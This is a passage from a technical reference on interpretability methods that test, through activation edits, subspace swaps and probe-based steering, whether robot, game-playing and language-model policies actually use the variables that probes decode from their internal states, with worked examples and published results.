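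The part of the behaviour that did not change could come from a second copy of the estimate that the edit missed. An average share of 0.5 could mean that every run changed halfway, or that half the runs changed completely and the others not at all, so it is worth plotting the runs individually. The ratio is also erratic when the target is close to the original, because its denominator is then nearly zero. The test therefore works best with two parameter values at which the policy normally behaves very differently.

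A robot's behaviour is usually a path and not a single force. *Causal Analysis of Robot Foundation Models Enables Efficiency Gains* extends the share to paths. With τ for a list of all the positions along a path,

E = ⟨τ_edited − τ_original, τ_target − τ_original⟩ / ‖τ_target − τ_original‖²

where ⟨·,·⟩ multiplies two lists entry by entry and adds up the products. For a single number, this reduces to the share defined above. The paper uses it on three policies that turn camera images and an instruction into movements. In one test, the robot sees an apple and a banana with the instruction to pick up the apple, and the experimenters copy in internal states from a run with the instruction to pick up the banana. The target is the path that the robot takes in the same scene when it has the instruction for the banana. In a policy called MolmoBot, a separate module produces the movements and reads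 from 36 layers. Replacing what it reads from layer 24 alone moved the path more than halfway to the target, and replacing three adjacent layers moved it almost 70 percent of the way.

E measures only movement towards the target. If the target path ends 10 centimetres to the left, and the edited path ends 10 centimetres to the left and 10 centimetres too high, E for the end point is 1. The experimenter should therefore also report the rest of the change,

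R = ‖(τ_edited − τ_original) − E·(τ_target − τ_original)‖ / ‖τ_target − τ_original‖

which is also 1 in this case, although it would be 0 for a perfect edit.

The same study includes a comparison in which a swap should have no effect. The donor run differs in both the instruction and the object arrangement, so the robot reaches for a different object in the same place. In all three policies, swaps at the layers that the movement module reads changed the path by at most 2.2 percent of the distance to the other object. This suggests that those layers pass on the target's location but not its identity.

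A similar comparison could show whether a robot hand's policy has stored a cube's weight or its mass. A 50-gram cube at 14 m/s² of gravity presses on the fingers as hard as a 100-gram cube at 7 m/s². If the policy stores weight, swapping the memory between those two environments should have little effect on how hard the hand grips, but if it stores mass, the grip should change.

### Dose, random directions and side effects

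A single edit doesn't show why the share is 0.5, but edits of several sizes help. Suppose the light cube weighs 50 grams, the heavy one weighs 150 grams, and the policy ordinarily grips a 100-gram cube with 5.5 N. If editing the light cube's estimate to 100 grams gives 4.75 N and editing it to 150 grams gives 5.5 N, the share is 0.5 both times, which is consistent with the memory holding a second, unedited copy of the estimate. If both edits give 5.5 N, the share is 1 for the first and 0.5 for the second, and the policy's response to the edited estimate seems to saturate.

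Very small edits have the opposite problem, because random variation between runs can hide their effect. Erramilli (2026), in *Mechanistic Tomography*, bounds the error in the measured effect per unit of edit size ε by

(L/2)·ε·κ² + τ/ε, plus sampling error that does not depend on ε

where L limits how sharply the network's response curves, κ is the length of the edit at ε = 1 and τ is the noise that remains in the measured response. The first term grows with the edit and the second shrinks, so the bound is smallest at ε = √(2τ / (L·κ²)). Running the original and edited simulations with the same random seed reduces τ and makes smaller edits informative.

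The usual control is an edit of equal length in a random direction, but this is a weak control when the memory is large. In 1,024 dimensions, a random direction typically has only about 1/32 of its length along any given direction, so the edit will mostly miss whatever the policy reads, and almost any meaningful edit will have a larger effect. A more demanding control adds the difference between two memories from environments with the same θ, since memories ordinarily vary in this way. Another is to edit a different parameter, such as damping in a test of mass.

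*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* matches edits by their effect instead of their length. It adjusts the strength of the edit along each direction until all the edits change a language model's predictions on neutral sentences by the same average amount, then compares their effects on the concept of interest. For a walking robot, the neutral situations could be moments when friction makes no difference, such as standing still on level ground. According to the study, edits that disturb neutral cases equally may still disturb the task unequally.

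An edit can succeed on its target and still change something else. Erramilli trained a small transformer to predict sequences generated by two independent random processes, so that the ideal estimate of each process was known exactly. Erramilli then used feedback to steer the network's estimate of the first process, but deliberately mixed half of the second into both the measurement and the direction of the edit. The error on the first estimate fell from 25.02 to 4.81, close to the 3.56 of an unmixed edit. But the second estimate, which should not have changed, moved more than before, by 0.079 instead of 0.037. A check of the first estimate alone would have missed this.

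The behaviours that an edit should not change depend on the parameter. Friction affects a robot's stride and probably its speed, so those may change after a friction edit. Comparing unedited runs at the original and edited friction values shows which behaviours should stay constant. If the robot's heading is the same on ice and on rough concrete, an edit that turns the robot has changed more than the friction estimate.

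### When a probe direction steers a robot

In the two-unit example, adding the probe's weights fails because the policy reads the memory along a different direction from the probe. Jeong, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis for Vision-Language-Action Models*, worked out when a probe's direction does steer a robot. They start with an idealized policy that chooses among action sequences u. Let ψ(u) be the outcome of a sequence, such as how far sideways the robot ends up. If the policy's probabilities depend on its internal state in a suitable exponential form and a linear probe predicts ψ(u) exactly, then moving the internal state a distance α along the right direction gives

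π_α(u) ∝ π₀(u)·exp(α·ψ(u))

Sequences with a higher ψ become more likely. The average outcome rises with α at a rate equal to the variance of ψ among the sequences the policy currently chooses. A variance is never negative, so the average never falls. But the variance shrinks as the policy concentrates on the most extreme sequences, which is why large edits saturate. In the simulated example, with 671 possible sequences, the average sideways position was 0, 0.134 and 0.255 at α = 0, 4 and 8, and could not exceed 0.688.

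They then tested OpenVLA-OFT, a large pretrained robot policy that turns images and an instruction into eight actions at a time. The task was to put two mugs on two plates. They compared several directions of equal length in the policy's internal state. One came from a probe for the current value of a quantity. Another came from a probe that predicts how the planned actions will change the quantity. A third came from backpropagating that second probe's prediction through the policy's output layers to find the change in internal state that would raise the prediction most. The table shows the median change in outcome, in millimetres, between pushes of −8 and +8.

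| Quantity | Current-value probe | Action-effect probe | Through the output layers | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Height of the gripper | −4.2 | 0.4 | 9.8 | 0.6 |
| Height of the white mug | −2.2 | 2.1 | 12.9 | −0.6 |
| Closeness of the white mug to its plate | −11.3 | 7.6 | 11.9 | −1.8 |
| Closeness of the yellow-and-white mug to its plate | 3.5 | 9.2 | 12.2 | −0.2 |

The probe predicted the white mug's current height with an R² of 0.956 on new episodes, but pushing the memory along the probe's direction lowered the mug slightly. The direction computed through the output layers nearly matched the best direction the simulator could supply, and the outcome rose steadily with the size of a push along it at 138 of 140 test states.

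This is good evidence that accurate decoding doesn't guarantee control. It is weaker evidence about use, because the third direction shows how to change the output layers' input to get an outcome, and such a direction exists for almost any outcome that the actions affect, even one that the policy never estimated. In the two-unit example, the corresponding direction for policy B is (0, 1), which changes B's action by 1 even though B ignores θ. A test of whether a policy uses a parameter needs a direction derived from how memories differ between environments.

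### Swaps that open dormant pathways

Researchers often copy only part of an internal state, because a whole-memory swap carries speed and gait phase along with the parameter. They choose a unit vector v and copy only the component along it:

h_new = h + [v·(h_donor − h)]·v

Distributed alignment search, a popular method, trains v so that the swap produces the desired output. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that a successful swap can be misleading. In one example, a network takes a number x, computes the internal state (x, 0, x), and multiplies it by the weights (0, 2, 1), so its output is x. The first unit is *disconnected*, because it varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The second is *dormant*, because it can affect the output but is always zero in ordinary runs, so only the third unit carries the signal.

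Now copy the component along (1, 1, 0)/√2 from a run with input x′. The state becomes

( (x + x′)/2, (x′ − x)/2, x )

and the output is 2·(x′ − x)/2 + x = x′. The swap appears to have found where the network stores x, although it never touched the unit that carries the signal. The difference in the disconnected unit has switched on the dormant one. The earlier example in which copying a mixture of m and s loosened a robot's grip has the same structure.

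Makelov and colleagues found the effect in GPT-2 Small, an old language model. In their task, the model reads about two people in a store and must name the one who receives something. They trained a direction to carry the order of the two names. The table shows how much each swap reduced the model's preference for the correct name. A reduction of 100 percent would leave no preference.

| What the swap copied | One internal layer (MLP layer 8) | The main stream of information after that layer |
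|---|---|---|
| The whole state | −8% | 123.6% |
| The trained direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The trained direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |

In the first column, copying the whole layer had a slightly negative effect, but copying one direction of it had a large effect, most of which vanished when the disconnected part of the direction was removed. The team concluded that this direction is an illusion. After further experiments on the direction in the second column, they concluded that it is genuine. The layer in the first column has 3,072 units that feed into 768, so at least 2,304 dimensions are disconnected. The last layer of the stair-climbing policy has 128 units and an estimated 13 outputs, so the same kind of illusion could occur there, though with fewer disconnected dimensions.

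In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), some of whom developed distributed alignment search, object to the word "illusion". They apply the test in the table's last row to the third unit of the three-unit network, which everybody agrees carries the signal. Its direction (0, 0, 1) has a disconnected part, (0, −0.4, 0.8), and removing that part leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). Using this remainder with x = 1 and x′ = 5 gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so the test rejects the correct direction.

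The calculation depends on leaving the remainder at its reduced length of about 0.45. The swap formula requires rescaling it to length 1, which makes it (0, 2, 1)/√5 and gives the full output of 5. The misleading direction leaves the same remainder after rescaling, because only one direction affects this network's output. Both directions therefore pass the rescaled test, so it can't separate a genuine direction from a misleading one in this network. Makelov and colleagues say the distinction is artificial here, because rotating the coordinates of the internal state exchanges the roles of the two directions. They argue that in a real network such a rotation would have to mix separate components.

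Wu and colleagues also consider the evidence from GPT-2 weak. In the internal layers, the trained directions made the model switch names in at most 4.2 percent of cases, while the model does the task correctly 91.6 percent of the time. Makelov and colleagues had defended their measure in advance, arguing that several parts of the network contribute to the answer, so one part that consistently removes half of the model's preference matters even if it rarely changes the answer alone.

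The two sides agree about the arithmetic but disagree about what a swap should establish. Wu and colleagues regard an effect of this kind as a real fact about the network's geometry. That is true, but a pathway that no ordinary run activates can't be evidence that a policy uses a parameter in ordinary runs.

Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, trace much of the problem to how researchers choose the direction. They prove that the effects of copying a state's perpendicular parts add up to the effect of copying the whole state, as long as the network responds approximately linearly. One part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest moves the output in the opposite direction. In the two-unit example, a matched run differs by (1, 0), and copying the whole memory changes A's action by 1. Copying the component along the direction 22.5 degrees from the first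 unit's axis changes it by 1.207, and copying the perpendicular component changes it by −0.207. A search for the largest effect would choose the 22.5-degree direction, but its larger effect would not make it a better representation of θ.

For policy B, the same search gives a false positive. Copying the whole memory has no effect, because the runs differ only in h₁ and B acts on h₂. But copying only the component along (1, 1)/√2 changes the memory by (0.5, 0.5), which changes B's action by 0.5. Here h₁ is disconnected, and h₂ serves as the dormant unit.

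In six small language models, Tanyel and Ayvaz examined 4,630 places where copying the whole state had no clear effect. A direction trained to produce a large effect had a clear effect at 4,300 of them. Summed over a wider set of places, the untrained difference between class averages produced 0.88 times the whole-state effect. The average gradient of the output produced 0.93 times that effect, and the direction halfway between these two produced 2.11 times. This favours the difference between class averages for editing a policy's memory, since nothing in its construction rewards a large effect.

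They recommend reporting every learned direction's effect next to that of a whole-state swap at the same place. If the whole-state swap has no effect but the direction does, the direction's effect is not evidence that the network uses that place. This check would have caught the problem in the first column of the GPT-2 table. They point out that it fails on the three-unit network, where the misleading swap has exactly the same effect as a whole-state swap. There the experimenter has to compare the swapped state with ordinary states. The second unit is always 0 in ordinary runs but is (x′ − x)/2 after the swap.

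### One edit, repeated edits and recovery

Editing a recurrent network's memory affects later time steps, and the best recent test of these effects uses a network that predicts motion rather than one that controls a robot. In *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models*, Liu and Chen (2026) trained a recurrent network with a memory of 192 numbers to predict how two discs move and collide. They wanted to change one disc's velocity in the memory once and have the network predict the resulting motion for 12 steps with no further observations.

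They built the edit from 1,024 pairs of runs with identical histories, in which one velocity component differed at a single step. They took the differences between the paired memories and kept the few directions that accounted for most of the variation. A linear formula converted a requested change in velocity into how far to move the memory along each direction. Edits with one or two directions failed their criteria, but edits with four met them. Before testing these edits, they checked that the network's predictions were right when it observed the changed velocity directly. Without that check, an edit could have failed because the network predicted badly.

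In three newly trained networks, 71 to 100 percent of the edited predictions met every criterion, depending on the network and on whether the discs collided. Two networks reached the required 80 percent in both situations, and the third fell short only in runs without collisions. Random edits of equal length and edits to the wrong disc failed in all three networks.

Edits to position gave a different result. After a disc was shifted by 0.05 to 0.20 units, the predictions met the accuracy criterion in all three networks tested, but they also met it after random edits and with no edit. Without these controls, the position edits would have appeared to work in every network. The shifts were apparently too small to change the motion enough for the criterion to detect.

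The effect of a velocity edit also spread quickly to other parts of the memory. By one measure, less than 3 percent of it remained in the four edited directions after one step, although the predictions stayed correct. Monitoring only those directions would therefore make it look as if the edit had disappeared. A probe trained at later time steps would be a better check.

Liu and Chen's network had two advantages over a robot policy. It had trained on runs in which velocities changed abruptly, so a sudden change was nothing new to it, and it received no observations that contradicted the edit. A policy in closed loop receives such evidence at every step. How fast the evidence undoes the edit depends on how the memory combines old and new information. In the earlier example with one noisy friction reading per step, the best estimate after t readings divides their sum by t + 1. An edit that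 raises this estimate by d after 20 readings still raises it by

d·21 / (21 + k)

after k more, so half of the edit remains 21 steps later. After only four readings, the same edit would halve in 5 steps. A memory that keeps 90 percent of its old value at each step behaves differently, because any edit halves in about 7 steps whenever the experimenter makes it. Editing at several moments and timing the recovery can therefore show which kind of estimate the policy keeps.

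To hold the estimate at a wrong value, the experimenter has to edit at every step. Adding the same vector each time is a mistake in a recurrent network because the additions accumulate. With 90 percent retention, they reach ten times the intended edit. The formula that reads the current estimate and sets it to the chosen value avoids this. Jeong and colleagues could push repeatedly without accumulation because their policy computes its internal state afresh from each observation. They recomputed the direction each time the policy planned, six times over 2.4 seconds. The gripper ended 20 centimetres from the white mug when they pushed it away, 11.8 without a push and 9 when they pushed it closer. When they aimed at the other mug instead, the gripper took a slightly different path but still went to the white mug first, so the edits biased the movement without changing the order of the task.

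Recovery also depends on how the policy acts after the edit, because its actions affect what it observes. Suppose a walking robot is on rough concrete, and an edit sets its friction estimate to that of ice. If the robot responds with short, careful steps that wouldn't slip on either surface, its observations may never contradict the edit. If it is on ice and the edit sets the estimate to that of concrete, it would take long strides and slip immediately, and the estimate should recover quickly. A policy that uses its friction estimate could therefore recover much more slowly from the first edit than from the second, so a slow recovery doesn't mean that the memory ignores new observations.

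A return to normal behaviour is weak evidence by itself, since trained policies also recover from random disturbances. A more specific test compares the edit with a real change in the environment. In one run, the floor changes from ice to concrete. In another, the robot has been on concrete all along, and its estimate is edited to "ice" at the same moment. Both robots are then on concrete with an estimate that fits ice. If the edit changed the same things a real period on ice would have, their strides should lengthen at about the same rate, and a probe's friction estimate should rise along with them. If the edited robot's stride returns to normal while the probe still indicates ice, something other than the decoded estimate probably caused the change in stride.

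## Published claims that were tested by intervention

As of December 2026, a literature search has found no study that edits a decoded friction, mass or thrust-to-weight ratio in the memory of a recurrent policy, though it may have missed one. Researchers have edited other decoded variables, mostly plans and goals in puzzles and small grid worlds. Some of these edits redirected the agent almost every time, and others had no effect.

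### Plans in Sokoban

The most thorough example is Bush and colleagues' study of a Sokoban agent. The player must push four boxes onto four targets and cannot pull them, so a careless push can make a level unsolvable. The agent has three recurrent layers, each with 32 numbers for every square of the 8 × 8 board. Besides the box-push probe described in an earlier section, Bush and colleagues trained one that uses the 32 numbers for a square to predict whether the agent will step onto that square again and, if so, from which direction. The agent sees the whole board, so these probes decode its plan rather than a hidden property of the environment.

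To test edits to the plan, the researchers designed levels with a long route and a short one, which the agent takes without intervention. At every step, they added the probe's weight vector for "never" to the 32 numbers for each square of the short route. At the start of the long route, they added the vector for the direction that leads along it, until the agent had gone that way. The edit succeeded if the agent solved the level by the long route. In one set of levels the agent had two routes, and in the other a box did. Each set had 25 designs, which became 200 levels when rotated and reflected. For comparison, the researchers made the same edits with random vectors of similar length. The table gives the average success rate over five trained probes or five random ones, with the standard deviation.

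| Layer | Agent's route, probe | Agent's route, random | Box's route, probe | Box's route, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% ± 0.5 | 33.7% ± 32.7 | 56.2% ± 1.4 | 31.5% ± 13.9 |
| 2 | 90.1% ± 1.9 | 29.8% ± 36.8 | 72.7% ± 1.1 | 30.9% ± 25.8 |
| 3 | 98.8% ± 0.0 | 27.8% ± 37.9 | 80.6% ± 2.4 | 4.1% ± 5.4 |

The random vectors did surprisingly well, and their results varied widely. Their five success rates had a mean of 27.8 percent and a standard deviation of 37.9, so at least one rate must have been about 69 percent or more. That set of vectors redirected the agent in most levels, even though nobody had trained the vectors to represent anything.

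The design of the levels may explain this. Only two routes lead to the goal, so anything that keeps the agent off the short route will probably send it along the long one. The memory also has only 32 numbers, so a random direction typically has about 18 percent of its length along any given direction, compared with 3 percent in a memory of 1,024 numbers. This makes a random direction more likely to affect something relevant. The experimenters also added the vector at every step, so it could build up in the memory.

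The results still support the conclusion that the agent acts on the plan. All five trained probes worked about equally well, while the random vectors ranged from useless to effective. The evidence is clearest for boxes in layer 3, where the trained vectors succeeded in 80.6 percent of levels and the random ones in 4.1 percent. It is weakest for boxes in layer 1, where the random vectors succeeded more than half as often as the trained ones. A stricter control would add the probe's vector for a wrong class, such as "left", in place of "never". Bush and colleagues also edited the plan towards the right solution in levels that the agent normally fails, and report that this changed its behaviour as expected. This is further evidence that the agent uses the plan, because damage to the memory would rarely help an agent solve a level.

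The researchers also saved a copy of the agent every million steps for the first 50 million steps of training. The better a probe could decode the plan from a copy, the more extra levels that copy solved when made to stand still for five steps before moving. This suggests the plan and the benefit of extra computing time developed together. Repeating the edits on the saved copies would show when the plan began to steer behaviour.

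### Decodable plans that steer weakly

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained a network of the same design and tested it on harder levels. Their edit is more careful. For a probe with weights p and a chosen reading α, they changed the memory h to

h_new = h + p · max(0, α − p·h) / ‖p‖²

This edit is the smallest change that raises the probe's reading to α, and it does nothing if the reading is already that high. Repeated edits therefore don't build up the way repeated additions of a fixed vector can. The researchers also set the readings for the other directions to zero, then counted how often the agent's action changed accordingly.

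Besides the two directions, they probed for which box the agent would move next and which target it would fill next. The table gives the probe's F1 score, which combines the fraction of its positive answers that are right with the fraction of true cases it finds. In the "best case" column, an edit counts as successful if any of the alternatives they tried had the intended effect.

| Decoded variable | Probe's score (F1) | Edits that worked, average | Edits that worked, best case |
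|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of a box | 86.4 | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Direction of the agent | 72.3 | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Next box | 74.2 | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Next target | 54.3 | 4.6% | 13.2% |

The next box can be decoded nearly as well as a box's direction, but edits to it worked about a ninth as often. The published table has no row for edits along random directions, but the three weaker variables partly serve as a control, because the same kind of edit to them mostly failed.

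The average score for a box's direction doesn't show that edits tended to fail when the new push would have led to an obvious dead end, such as a box stuck against a wall. The researchers therefore added the best-case score, which gives each box three chances to move in a different direction. They suggest that the failures may come from editing only the square on which the box, target or agent stood, because the rest of the memory still encoded the old plan and conflicted with the edit. When they stopped editing, the network usually formed a better plan and followed it.

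The two studies seem to disagree about how reliably edits change the agent's direction, but their tests were very different. Bush and colleagues redirected their agent in at least 90 percent of levels, while the edits by Taufeeque and colleagues worked only 7.1 percent of the time. Bush and colleagues edited many squares throughout an easy level with two good routes and checked which route the agent took. Taufeeque and colleagues edited one square in a hard level and checked the agent's next action.

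The same team later worked out what individual units in the 2024 network represent, without using probes (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*). The network has 96 channels, each holding one number for every square of the board. The team inspected all of them and found 20 that are active where a box will later move in a particular direction, 10 that do this for the agent, and 29 that combine several directions. They call these 59 the path channels. The other 37 mostly hold the next action or the positions of objects, or have no clear meaning.

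Setting a channel directly turned out to steer the agent better than moving the memory along a probe's direction.

| What they edited | Edits that changed the action as intended |
|---|---|
| Box channels | 86.3% |
| Probe for a box's direction | 82.5% |
| Agent channels | 53.2% |
| Probe for the agent's direction | 20.7% |

The probe scores are the best-case scores from 2024 and came from harder levels, so the comparison is approximate. But edits to the agent's direction worked more than twice as often through the channels as through the probes. The paper attributes the remaining gap between boxes and the agent to the fact that the agent channels matter only when the agent isn't pushing a box, while the data included moments when it was. Edits to the channels that hold the next action worked 99 percent of the time, which is unsurprising because the network computes its output from them.

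They also tested the plan by removal, using a method that works for any recurrent policy. At each step, they set a channel's previous value to zero and let the network recompute it from the current observation and the other channels, so the channel could respond to current input but not store anything. Doing this to the 59 path channels cut the solve rate by 57.6 percent. Doing it to the 37 other channels cut the rate by 10.5 percent, while doing it to 37 randomly chosen path channels cut it by 41.3 percent, so the number of channels doesn't explain the difference.

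Some channels store moves for later. When two boxes must cross the same square in different directions, the second box's move is stored in a long-term channel until the first box has passed. The move then appears in a short-term channel. An edit to the long-term channel might therefore change the route without affecting the next few actions.

### Look-ahead in chess and routing

Jenner and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied the network inside Leela Chess Zero, a strong chess engine, without the explicit search through possible moves that Leela normally combines with it. The network has 15 layers and about 109 million weights, and it keeps a separate internal vector for each of the 64 squares, according to *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025). The version they used receives only the current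 position and has no memory of earlier ones, so any information about future moves must arise while the network processes that position.

"Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network" tested a network on puzzles that have a single best sequence of moves and are hard to judge without thinking ahead. The study replaced the network's vector at one square with the vector from a run on an altered position and measured the effect on its choice of move. The effect was unusually large at the square where a piece would land on a later move. The study also disabled individual attention heads, which pass information between squares, and trained a probe to predict a later move.

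This is good evidence that the network uses information about those squares, at least in puzzles of this kind. But the swap is closer to a removal than to an edit, because it mostly shows that the right move becomes less likely. To edit the plan, one would put a different later move into the network and check whether the network now played the first move that leads to that later move.

A follow-up shows that information can influence a network's calculation without determining its move. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeats these analyses on puzzles that the network "forgets", where intermediate layers favour the right move but the final output does not. On these puzzles, either the look-ahead fails or it works and later layers override it. According to the paper's subtitle, learned priors override look-ahead.

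Askari, Teymourian and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Decision-Making Mechanisms in Neural Routing Solvers*, ran a similar test on networks that plan delivery routes. They found that linear probes could predict several future stops from the internal states of one network, LEHD. At a given step, they worked out the route the network would have followed if it had taken its second choice for the next stop. They then strengthened the representations of the later stops on that route, leaving those of the first and second choices unchanged. This made the network more likely to take the second choice.

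The LEHD study's controls are a good model for other studies. One used random directions of equal length. The other applied the edit to stops at unrelated points on the route, to check whether strengthening any future stop would have had the same effect. However, LEHD learned from worked examples rather than by reinforcement learning, and the study measured a change in the network's preferences, not in its whole route.

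### A partner's goal that decodes but barely steers

*Do Model-free RL Agents Represent Each Other's Intent?*, a 2026 blog post, applied the method of Bush and colleagues to two agents on a 9 × 7 grid with three corridors, each leading to a goal. Each agent was told only its own goal and had to infer its partner's by watching it move. They received a penalty if they entered a narrow passage together.

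A linear probe on one agent's memory predicted the partner's corridor with an F1 that rose from 0.344 (chance) at the start to 0.903 by the fifth step. The author then added the probe's weight vector for a corridor to the agent's memory, scaled to the same length as the memory vector. This shifted the agent's action probabilities slightly at that step but didn't change its longer-term behaviour. Only edits towards the right-hand corridor had a larger effect than a random vector, by a factor of just 1.35.

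The decoding result is also less secure than its score suggests. By the fifth step, the partner has probably moved towards its corridor, so its position on the grid may reveal its goal. The post reports no probe on the current observation, which would show whether the memory adds information about the goal. The author also points out that the two agents share weights, so the probe may be decoding something that comes from this sharing rather than an inference from the partner's movements.

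The agent may also have had little reason to act on its partner's goal. It knew its own destination, so the partner's goal probably mattered only when the two were about to meet. A comparison with an agent that receives its partner's goal as an input, as in the second section, would show how much this information helps. If it barely helps, no edit should change the agent's behaviour much.

The author's explanation is that the policy and the probe read the memory along different directions. This could also be true, since the two-unit example in the section on editing failed for this reason. The author then tried a standard recurrent network that plays the cooperative cooking game Overcooked. Adding the vector for "dish" to its 64-number memory cut the team's score by 20 points. This is no better evidence of use, because any damage to the memory can lower the score.

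### A language model's map of a grid

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight language model from OpenAI, as it moved through a grid towards a goal. The model received the whole grid as text at every step. A nonlinear probe of its internal state just before it began to reason identified the contents of a grid square with up to 75.7 percent accuracy, compared with 39.1 percent for a linear probe on grids of the same size. The decoded maps were blurred, with the agent and the goal spread over several neighbouring squares.

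They first compared the model's moves with its decoded map, without intervening. On average, 82.5 percent of its moves were optimal on the decoded map and about 87 percent on the real grid. Of the moves that were wrong on the real grid, 57.9 percent would have been right on the decoded map. They suggest that a substantial share of the mistakes came from an inaccurate map rather than a failure to pursue the goal. That is plausible, but one or two of the four possible moves are usually optimal in an open grid, so a random wrong move would often fit the decoded map by chance. Comparing the moves with maps decoded from other grids would show how often this happens.

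To test the map directly, the researchers made pairs of 7 × 7 grids that differed in the position of the agent or the goal, so that no move was optimal in both, and kept only pairs that the model handled correctly. They then copied the model's internal state from one run to the other at four places in the text, and at layers 7, 15 and 23 separately. The chosen move didn't change in any of 456 runs. If the runs were divided evenly, each combination of place, layer and direction had 19. In a control where both grids had the same optimal move, swaps left the move unchanged in all 144 runs.

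Swapping the states of all layers at once did change the move, but only at the grid text or just before the answer. The result at the grid text is not very informative, because replacing every layer's state there is almost the same as showing the model the other grid, which should change the move anyway.

The failure of the single-layer swaps is weak evidence that the model doesn't use a map, because the original grid was still in its input and later layers could recover the true positions from it. Similarly, if a recurrent policy's sensors revealed a parameter at every step, an edit to its memory would compete with a direct reading. The recorded outcome was also coarse, since a swap could have made the other move more likely without making it the model's choice.

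### A robot model that ignores changed instructions

For OpenVLA, a robot model that turns camera images and instructions into movements, the difficulty appears before any edit. In *STAGE*, Jin, Liang and Shen (2026) kept the image and the robot's position the same and changed only the instruction, for example from "pick up the black bowl" to "pick up the ramekin". A separate vision-language model identified the new target in every case, and linear probes could also decode it from OpenVLA's internal states.

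Jin and colleagues found that the robot's movement hardly changed when the target did. They counted a movement as different if the change was larger than 95 percent of those caused by rewording an instruction. By that standard, 6.8 percent of movements changed with the target, compared with about 5 percent from rewording alone. When they described the target by its position relative to another object, the figure was 7.7 percent. A different robot model, Octo, responded to a new target 42.7 percent of the time, so the problem is much worse in some models than in others.

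Movements at a single moment can be similar for two targets that lie in the same direction, so Jin and colleagues also tested widely separated targets. They found the same weak response. They also swapped some internal states, which had a limited effect, and they make no claim about which internal states cause the movements.

The first test in this reference, comparing behaviour across values, would catch this case before anyone trained a probe. OpenVLA learned from recorded demonstrations, where the scene alone often reveals which object the robot should pick up. A policy trained this way can therefore score well without using the instruction, just as a robust walking policy can do well without using the friction value.

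### Why a failed edit doesn't prove disuse

An edit can fail because it moves the memory in the wrong direction. The best evidence comes from the Sokoban network, where edits to the agent's direction worked 20.7 percent of the time through a probe and 53.2 percent through the channels. Someone with only the probe result might have concluded that the network mostly ignored the agent's direction.

The result of an edit also depends on its strength. Taufeeque and colleagues found in 2024 that weak edits may not produce the intended behaviour and that strong ones can make the agent act at random, so they searched for the best strength for each probe. The two-agent study reports only one strength. If an edit fails at a single strength, one can't tell whether the policy doesn't use the variable or the edit was too weak or too strong.

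The rest of the network can also cancel the effect of a successful edit. Edits did not readily change a Sokoban box's path when the new path led to a dead end, and the chess network sometimes computed the right move in its middle layers but output a different one. In both cases the information was used in the calculation. Similarly, a policy could respond to an edited friction estimate only when the new gait would keep the robot upright. Testing several edited values, as was done with alternative directions for a box, can reveal this.

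Swapping in a policy's entire memory from another run helps explain why an edit along the probe's direction had no effect. If the policy walks as if on ice when given its memory from a run on ice, the memory carries something that affects the gait, and the edit missed it. If the swap also has no effect, at several moments and several frictions, the policy is probably not relying on its memory for friction. None of the negative results above includes a convincing version of this test.

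### Handing a memory to another agent

Some studies test what a memory can be used for by giving it to a different agent. As an earlier section described, Wijmans and colleagues gave a blind navigation agent's final memory to a second agent, which then did better than agents that started the same journey with an empty memory.

The first agent's paths were 62.9 percent as efficient as the shortest path, and the second agent's were 85.0 percent, close to the 84 percent of the best agents with cameras. But the second agent beat the empty-memory control by only about 13 points, so the control must have reached about 72 percent. Roughly 9 of the 22 points between the two agents therefore came from something other than the memory, such as the way the second agents trained.

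The memory helped just as much on the way back from the goal to the start, which counts against the idea that it merely stored a sequence of actions to repeat. The second agent also took shortcuts that the first had missed, often cutting out detours. Probes for past positions were less accurate on those detours, which suggests that the first agent's memory had lost them.

The experiment doesn't show how the first agent used its memory. That agent needs some kind of memory, since agents without one almost never reached the goal. But a second network trained to exploit whatever the memory contains can use it for a different purpose than the first agent did.

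An agent's sensors also affect what its memory contains. When the researchers repeated the map decoding on agents with a depth camera, they found no conclusive evidence of a map, although such agents can navigate well. They suspect that, without sight, the task was hard enough that agents needed a map.

### Comparing a policy with an ideal observer

For simple tasks, one can compute the best possible policy and check whether a trained network works the same way. *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues, 2020) tests this on ten prediction tasks and four gambling tasks. In one gambling task, the agent repeatedly chooses between two slot machines with unknown chances of paying out. These chances are environment parameters, drawn anew for each episode. The best possible policy needs to remember only four numbers, the wins and losses on each machine.

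They treated both players as machines that update a state after every input. With s for the ideal player's state, x for the input, g and f for its update and output, and g′ and f′ for those of the network, the network imitates the ideal player if some map φ satisfies

φ( g(x, s) ) = g′( x, φ(s) )

f(x, s) = f′( x, φ(s) )

Using φ to translate the four counts into a network memory and then updating that memory should give the same result as updating the counts first and translating afterwards. The network's choice from the translated memory should also match the ideal player's. The researchers trained φ to predict the network's memory from the counts, then measured how much the choices differed. They also ran the comparison in the opposite direction, from memory to counts. The differences were small in almost all tasks.

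The output half of this test is close to an edit. The experimenters build a memory from the counts and the network acts from it, so different counts lead to different choices. However, this replaces the whole memory, and the network receives no conflicting evidence because the slot machines reveal only wins and losses. A walking robot would continually get new evidence about the floor, which could conflict with an edited memory.

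The state half of the test is weaker, because in many tasks translating between states worked about as well for untrained networks as for trained ones. Mikulik and colleagues suspect that random weights already preserve much of the history, which an earlier section also gave as the cause of high probe scores on untrained networks.

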